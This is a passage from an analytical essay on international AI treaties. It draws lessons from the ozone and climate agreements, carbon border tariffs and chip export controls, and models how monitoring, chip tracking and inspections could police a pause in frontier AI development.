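| Cost of breaking a promise | Possible loss of the same trade | Larger cuts later, which the country can avoid | Criticism |
| Duration | Permanent | Five years | Permanent, with new pledges every five years |

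A shallow treaty can still be the better choice. Suppose the penalty for staying out is only 0.5. Only three of the six countries then join a treaty requiring the full precaution, for a total gain of 9 after penalties. Now suppose each country that takes a half-strength version gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.5. It costs that country only 0.9, because countries take the cheapest steps first. After counting its own benefit, a country loses 0.4 by joining, which is less than the penalty, so all six join and together gain 12.6. Harstad discusses a similar result from research on climate treaties, described as "modesty may pay".

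European governments also tried offering to do more if others did. In 1992 they proposed a carbon tax on the condition that other rich countries adopted it too, and dropped it when the others refused. Before Kyoto, they offered a 15% emissions cut on similar terms and settled for 8%. AI companies that say they would pause if everyone else did are making the same kind of offer. The European record suggests such an offer has little effect unless those who refuse it lose something by refusing.

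Harstad describes another problem with climate agreements. A country that has already invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so negotiators tend to give it a tighter limit. Countries that expect this invest less before the talks. A government might similarly delay building up its AI testing and security if it expected negotiators to give the best-prepared countries the strictest rules. A longer agreement reduces this problem, but it also fixes limits for a future that nobody can predict well.

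### A club with a tariff

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed to solve Kyoto's membership problem with a tariff. Club members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and tax all imports from non-members at a single low rate. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

In Nordhaus's model, no region joined the agreement without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5% tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. When the model started with Kyoto's original members and no tariff, the agreement collapsed every time.

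His example for the United States, with other rich countries already in the club and a carbon price of $25, shows why the tariff works. The figures are in billions of dollars a year:

| Tariff on non-members | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 |

Without the tariff, joining would cost the United States an extra $11.6 billion in emission cuts and reduce its own climate damage by only an extra $3.4 billion. The tariff would cost the country $15.6 billion if it stayed out and bring it $36.7 billion if it joined, because members tax imports from the countries still outside. Since members gain by imposing the tariff, their threat to do so is credible.

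Nordhaus assumed that international trade law would allow the tariff and that outsiders would not retaliate. He also warned that a club could endanger the open trading system. Bourany (2024) later used a model to recommend a carbon tax of $110 and a tariff of 50%, but Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran still stayed out of the club in that model. A low tariff may therefore be enough for modest cuts but far too weak for deep ones.

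The closest thing in practice is the EU's carbon border charge, which took full effect in January 2026. It covers imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, and its first-quarter price was €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide, according to S&P Global (2026). Importers will first have to pay in September 2027, for goods imported during 2026, according to ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets. The charge starts low because European producers still get most of their permits free and the EU reduces the charge on imports to match.

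*A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) explains that the EU created its carbon border charge to protect its producers from competitors with lower carbon costs. The charge is not a penalty for staying out of a club, because it depends on the emissions from making each product. A clean factory pays little even if its government has no climate policy. A company with several factories can also send its cleanest output to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) reports that EU governments wanted new rules against this practice. AI developers could similarly sell their best-tested model in a strict market and run riskier ones elsewhere.

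Still, the charge gives other governments a reason to set their own carbon prices. SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* reports that importers can deduct carbon prices paid abroad, including in China, India and Turkey. A government that prices carbon can therefore collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey issued binding rules for its own carbon market in August 2026, but the charge may not be the main reason, because Turkey also has a national target of net zero emissions by 2053.

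Iceland and Norway will join the EU's carbon border levy in January 2027. EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on 1 December to expand and strengthen the levy, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026).

### What countries could withhold over AI

An AI treaty would also protect countries that don't join, so its members would have to withhold something other than safety to give those countries a reason to join. The main candidates are chips, access to members' markets and access to their models.

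Chips are the most promising thing to withhold. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that algorithms and data are easy to copy, share and steal, whereas the supply chain for computing power has several chokepoints. But a penalty encourages a country to join only if joining ends the penalty. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 to slow a rival, not because China refused a safety agreement. If China expects to go without the best chips whatever it signs, the restriction may slow it down but gives it no reason to sign. Each year of restrictions also encourages China to make better chips of its own, which weakens any later threat to withhold them.

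Losing access to a market hurts a country whose companies depend on exports, but the United States and China have large markets at home. If a government values the military power it would gain from leading in AI at 10, losing export sales it values at 3 will not change its mind.

Access to models matters more to the many countries that don't build frontier AI. They might agree to common rules in return for cheap access to models and computing power, much as poorer countries accepted the ozone treaty partly because of the Multilateral Fund. But good open-weight models make this offer less attractive, because anyone can download them. Providing access may also spread capabilities with military uses, a tension Blomquist and colleagues identify in sharing safety advances.

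*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal to combine these penalties. They suggest an international body that would certify jurisdictions instead of individual companies, by checking whether each jurisdiction's laws meet agreed safety standards and whether it enforces them. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs. They modelled the proposal on the international bodies that oversee aviation and shipping and combat money laundering.

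Certifying countries would take far fewer international inspectors than visiting every developer, and each government could write its own laws as long as they met the standard. Shipping shows that such a system can work well. According to the Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, ships now carry more than 99% of oil under the rules of an international treaty on marine pollution. Once enough ports insisted on those rules, few would admit a tanker that broke them.

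The import ban would be harder to apply. The ozone treaty's negotiators planned a similar ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, and dropped it after experts found it impracticable. If most companies use AI somewhere in their work, customs officers won't be able to tell which goods to stop. A ban on chips and AI services would be much closer to the part of the ozone treaty that worked. Even so, the proposal covers only civilian AI, so a certified country could still race to develop AI in its military laboratories.

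### The United States, China and the United Nations

The two leading countries were far from such a treaty in late 2026. Both governments had rejected Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, and the Trump administration preferred its voluntary accord with American companies.

After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, Axios and Reuters reported that the US and Chinese governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. An incident channel needs little enforcement, because both sides benefit from a warning that prevents a misunderstanding. It also requires no restraint from either side, so it is a very shallow agreement in the sense used by Downs and his co-authors.

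China has called for governance through international institutions and has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by researchers mainly from Beijing, favours a system centred on the UN. It opposes export controls and argues that they have not effectively stopped AI from spreading. The two countries therefore disagree about the most useful penalty, chip restrictions, which China regards as part of the problem.

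The UN General Assembly has set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel could help governments agree on the facts, as scientists did for ozone. But neither body can inspect a developer or penalise a country.

In Barrett's model, cooperation is easier to sustain between two countries than among six. Two patient countries can always sustain full cooperation, because it is then worthwhile for the victim to punish a cheat. The United States and China might therefore begin with an agreement between themselves and use their combined control over chips and markets to bring in others. Both would have to prefer joint restraint to a race, and the moratorium model discussed earlier suggests that this depends on how much they fear losing control of AI.

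Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation is the form of agreement with the strongest precedent. Countries that already have a technology stop others from getting its dangerous forms but share some of its benefits with them. This could limit the spread of frontier AI, but it would not slow down those already in the lead. They also suggest an international monopoly, in which a single organisation would control the most advanced AI. This would end the race between members and need less intrusive monitoring, but countries would have to give up some sovereignty to an organisation with enormous power.

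### Where the comparison with ozone fails

The main difference from AI is that companies could replace CFCs. A refrigerator with a different chemical still keeps food cold, and the old producers could profit from the change. For a government that wants the most capable system before its rival has one, slower or safer AI is a poor substitute. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

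Industrial countries would have gained from banning CFCs even if they had acted alone. A country that slows its own AI development, by contrast, loses growth and perhaps security, and its rivals may carry on. Researchers could also measure the ozone layer and trace the damage to particular chemicals, whereas experts still disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about how large a penalty is reasonable.

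Agreement on AI may be easier in one respect, because few countries can train a frontier model, whereas nearly all used CFCs. An effective AI treaty could therefore start with far fewer members. This advantage will shrink if training becomes cheaper or developers release the weights of dangerous models.

The ozone treaty's members also had time to strengthen a weak initial agreement. They tightened it repeatedly over two decades, and the ozone layer could recover from the damage added by countries that joined late. An AI treaty could also be strengthened over time if the harm from AI built up gradually. But if one unsafe system could cause a catastrophe, a treaty that left out a single capable country might fail before its members could strengthen it.

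## Can a breach be seen in time to answer it?

An AI treaty could also fail if a country joined it and then broke it in secret. Other countries can retaliate or impose penalties only after they notice a breach, and by then the cheating country may already have what it wanted. The same problem arises between firms that hide their progress from each other.

### Catching a cheat in time

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation they may have an interest in breaking. If a country knows when inspectors will come, it can cheat between visits, so inspectors do better to come at random times. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) adds that an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it. Without that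 commitment, an inspector who expects everyone to comply is tempted to save the cost of inspecting, as Alalawi and colleagues' regulators were.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a "critical time", the longest that a breach can go unnoticed before the agreement fails in its purpose. If inspectors are equally likely to discover a breach in any month, and take ten months on average, they have a 70% chance of discovering it in time when the critical time is 12 months, but only a 26% chance when it is three months. To deter a developer that gains 1.5 by cheating, the penalty would have to be 2.1 in the first case and 5.8 in the second, even though inspectors discover breaches at the same rate in both.

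The response window is the time between noticing a breach and the breach becoming decisive. If a breach would become decisive after 12 months and inspectors notice it after 10, the window is two months.

### A pause that gets harder to police

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development for 36 months. One is six months ahead of the other. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research and keep adding chips. Some inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the others. The results illustrate that scenario and are not estimates of how long a real agreement would last.

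The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that reach it from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, so diffusion slows. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, although it starts only six months behind.

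A simpler example shows why this catch-up time shrinks during a pause. Suppose the gap is 100 points. The follower gains 2 points a month from its own research and also closes the remaining gap by copying, at a continuous rate of 10% a month, so it catches up in about 18 months. Now suppose both countries first pause for a year. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year, so after the pause the follower's own research would bring it 4 points a month. The gap would still be 100 points, but a secret programme would close it in about 12.5 months.

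In the full model, catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two years. If inspectors take ten months to notice a breach, the leader has two months to respond to one that begins at the start of the pause and none to respond to one that begins a year later. Anyone comparing the two countries' best models over those two years would see no change.

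Whether the pause lasts also depends on what each government could gain by breaking it. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they split evenly unless one of them pulls ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

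| Outcome for one country | Payoff before monitoring costs |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and nobody responds in time | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while the other advances | 0.6 |

A successful secret advance is worth 0.7 more than the pause to the country that makes it. If the other country notices in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheating country ends up in a race worth 1.5 less than the pause. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

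As catch-up time shrinks, the two countries need more monitoring to keep that chance at 32%. Neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because a country paying more than that would do better in an open race.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Value of the pause after that cost | Value of an open race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 | 1 |
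| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 1 |

The monitoring cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when catch-up time is 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter a breach, but both governments would rather race than pay for inspections.

Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pause worthwhile until month 31.8, when the scheduled restart is too close for a secret advance to succeed first. Doubling the cost rules out the pause from the start. If a government needs one month to restart its programme after discovering a breach, the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two months, the date falls to month 10.9.

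The agreement could also require the follower to match the leader's safety research, with checks that it does. Gan calculates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32%. Cutting the example's 10% risk by that much raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then willing to pay more for monitoring and has less to gain by cheating, so the pause remains worthwhile until month 25.5.

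### How far to trust the dates

The dates change a lot if the countries are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even without diffusion. A pause between such countries never becomes worthwhile at the original monitoring cost, though it could begin at half that cost. The leader might also cheat, in which case Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer. If that time shrinks as compute grows, the last workable date can be as early as month 12.4.

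On the other hand, the example assumes that a follower wins something decisive just by overtaking a paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that final milestone matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

More danger can make the agreement harder to keep. The 40% risk from an open race is lower than the 80% risk of catastrophe from an immediate race in the underlying scenario. Under the scenario's own risks, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a breach by racing. The follower can work this out, so monitoring doesn't deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough that the leader's threat to race is believable, but the pause stops being worthwhile at month 10.4.

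A 32% chance of detection also gives little protection against a government that cheats anyway, perhaps because it overestimates its ability to hide. Such a government would go undetected 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need six times as much monitoring. This would cost each of them about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 they gain by pausing. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could end a pause that nobody had broken.

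### Finding the chips

To police limits on computing power, inspectors have to track new chips, find existing ones, and know what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think tracking new chips is manageable because so few companies can make them. For example, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

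Existing chips are harder to find. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it has looked only for large data centres, and the ones it has identified house just 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips to an owner, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

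Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. The table gives the size of a site in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Chips at the site | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant that is unusually large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

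The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from one open study, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but governments can also disguise sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

The strictest proposals require inspectors to find much smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s and prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could reach that limit in about a month. Better algorithms will also reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs, so any fixed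 limit will protect less over time.

### Knowing what the chips are doing

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assess which agreements states could check now and which they could check after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Now | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
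| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A pause needs the ability to regulate what data centres compute, which states don't yet have. The difficulty is to prove that a computation followed the rules without revealing its contents. Harack and colleagues suggest doing this in three steps:

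1. Equipment in the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes what the data were without disclosing them.
2. The operator later sends the actual data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and inspected.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the code, test them against the rules, and release only the result.

Some leading chips can already produce such commitments. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes adding new network equipment to record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build network devices within months, whereas redesigned chips would take years to spread, but they leave open how much it would cost to install them everywhere. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues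 (2025) conclude that states need significant research progress before they can check compliance confidently.

Some simpler checks are already possible. Inspectors can visit a data centre and count its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes such visits as usable today, but they take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can also rerun a declared training run to check the declaration, but this doesn't detect undeclared runs. An evaluator inside a company, like METR's staff at Anthropic, might hear about an undeclared project. Harack and colleagues think that countries could set up checks comparatively quickly if they relied on people, but that such checks are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

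If inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires the owner to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is much easier to check, but countries would also lose the chips' harmless uses.

Governments could test some of these methods before they have a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes video inspections of data centres and audits of the computing power that cloud companies provide to customers, initially to enforce American export controls. A treaty would still need sanctions, because these methods only detect violations.

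### When inspections reveal too much

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Inspections can also expose a country's secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to convince one country that the other is complying, but not so much that the inspecting country would do better to attack or build up its own forces. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the countries cannot reach a deal, even if a deal would leave both better off.

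Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest example. It had come close to building nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and had hidden much of the programme, so the United States wanted thorough inspections. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and to question the security office that hid the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him.

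Iraq obstructed these inspections, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons. But it had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings show his officials discussing whether inspections would endanger the regime, so the concern was more than an excuse for outsiders. A government that refuses to open an AI data centre may similarly be protecting something other than a forbidden training run.

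The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles shows how to reduce the problem. Satellites could not reliably track these missiles because they were on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The cryptographic checks that Harack and colleagues propose would do something similar for AI.

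Coe and Vaynman also explain why the great powers limited large warships between the world wars but not armies or aircraft. Spies could easily see a battleship during the years it took to build, whereas a country could quickly convert civilian aircraft and factories to military use. A large data centre is hard to hide, like a battleship, but its chips are as easy to convert as civilian aircraft, since they can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Rivals might therefore agree on the number and size of large data centres long before they agree to let inspectors check training runs.

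Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit them without learning other secrets. This doesn't help with data centres that do military work themselves. If a treaty exempts them, a government can train a forbidden model there, but if the treaty covers them, the government may refuse to sign.
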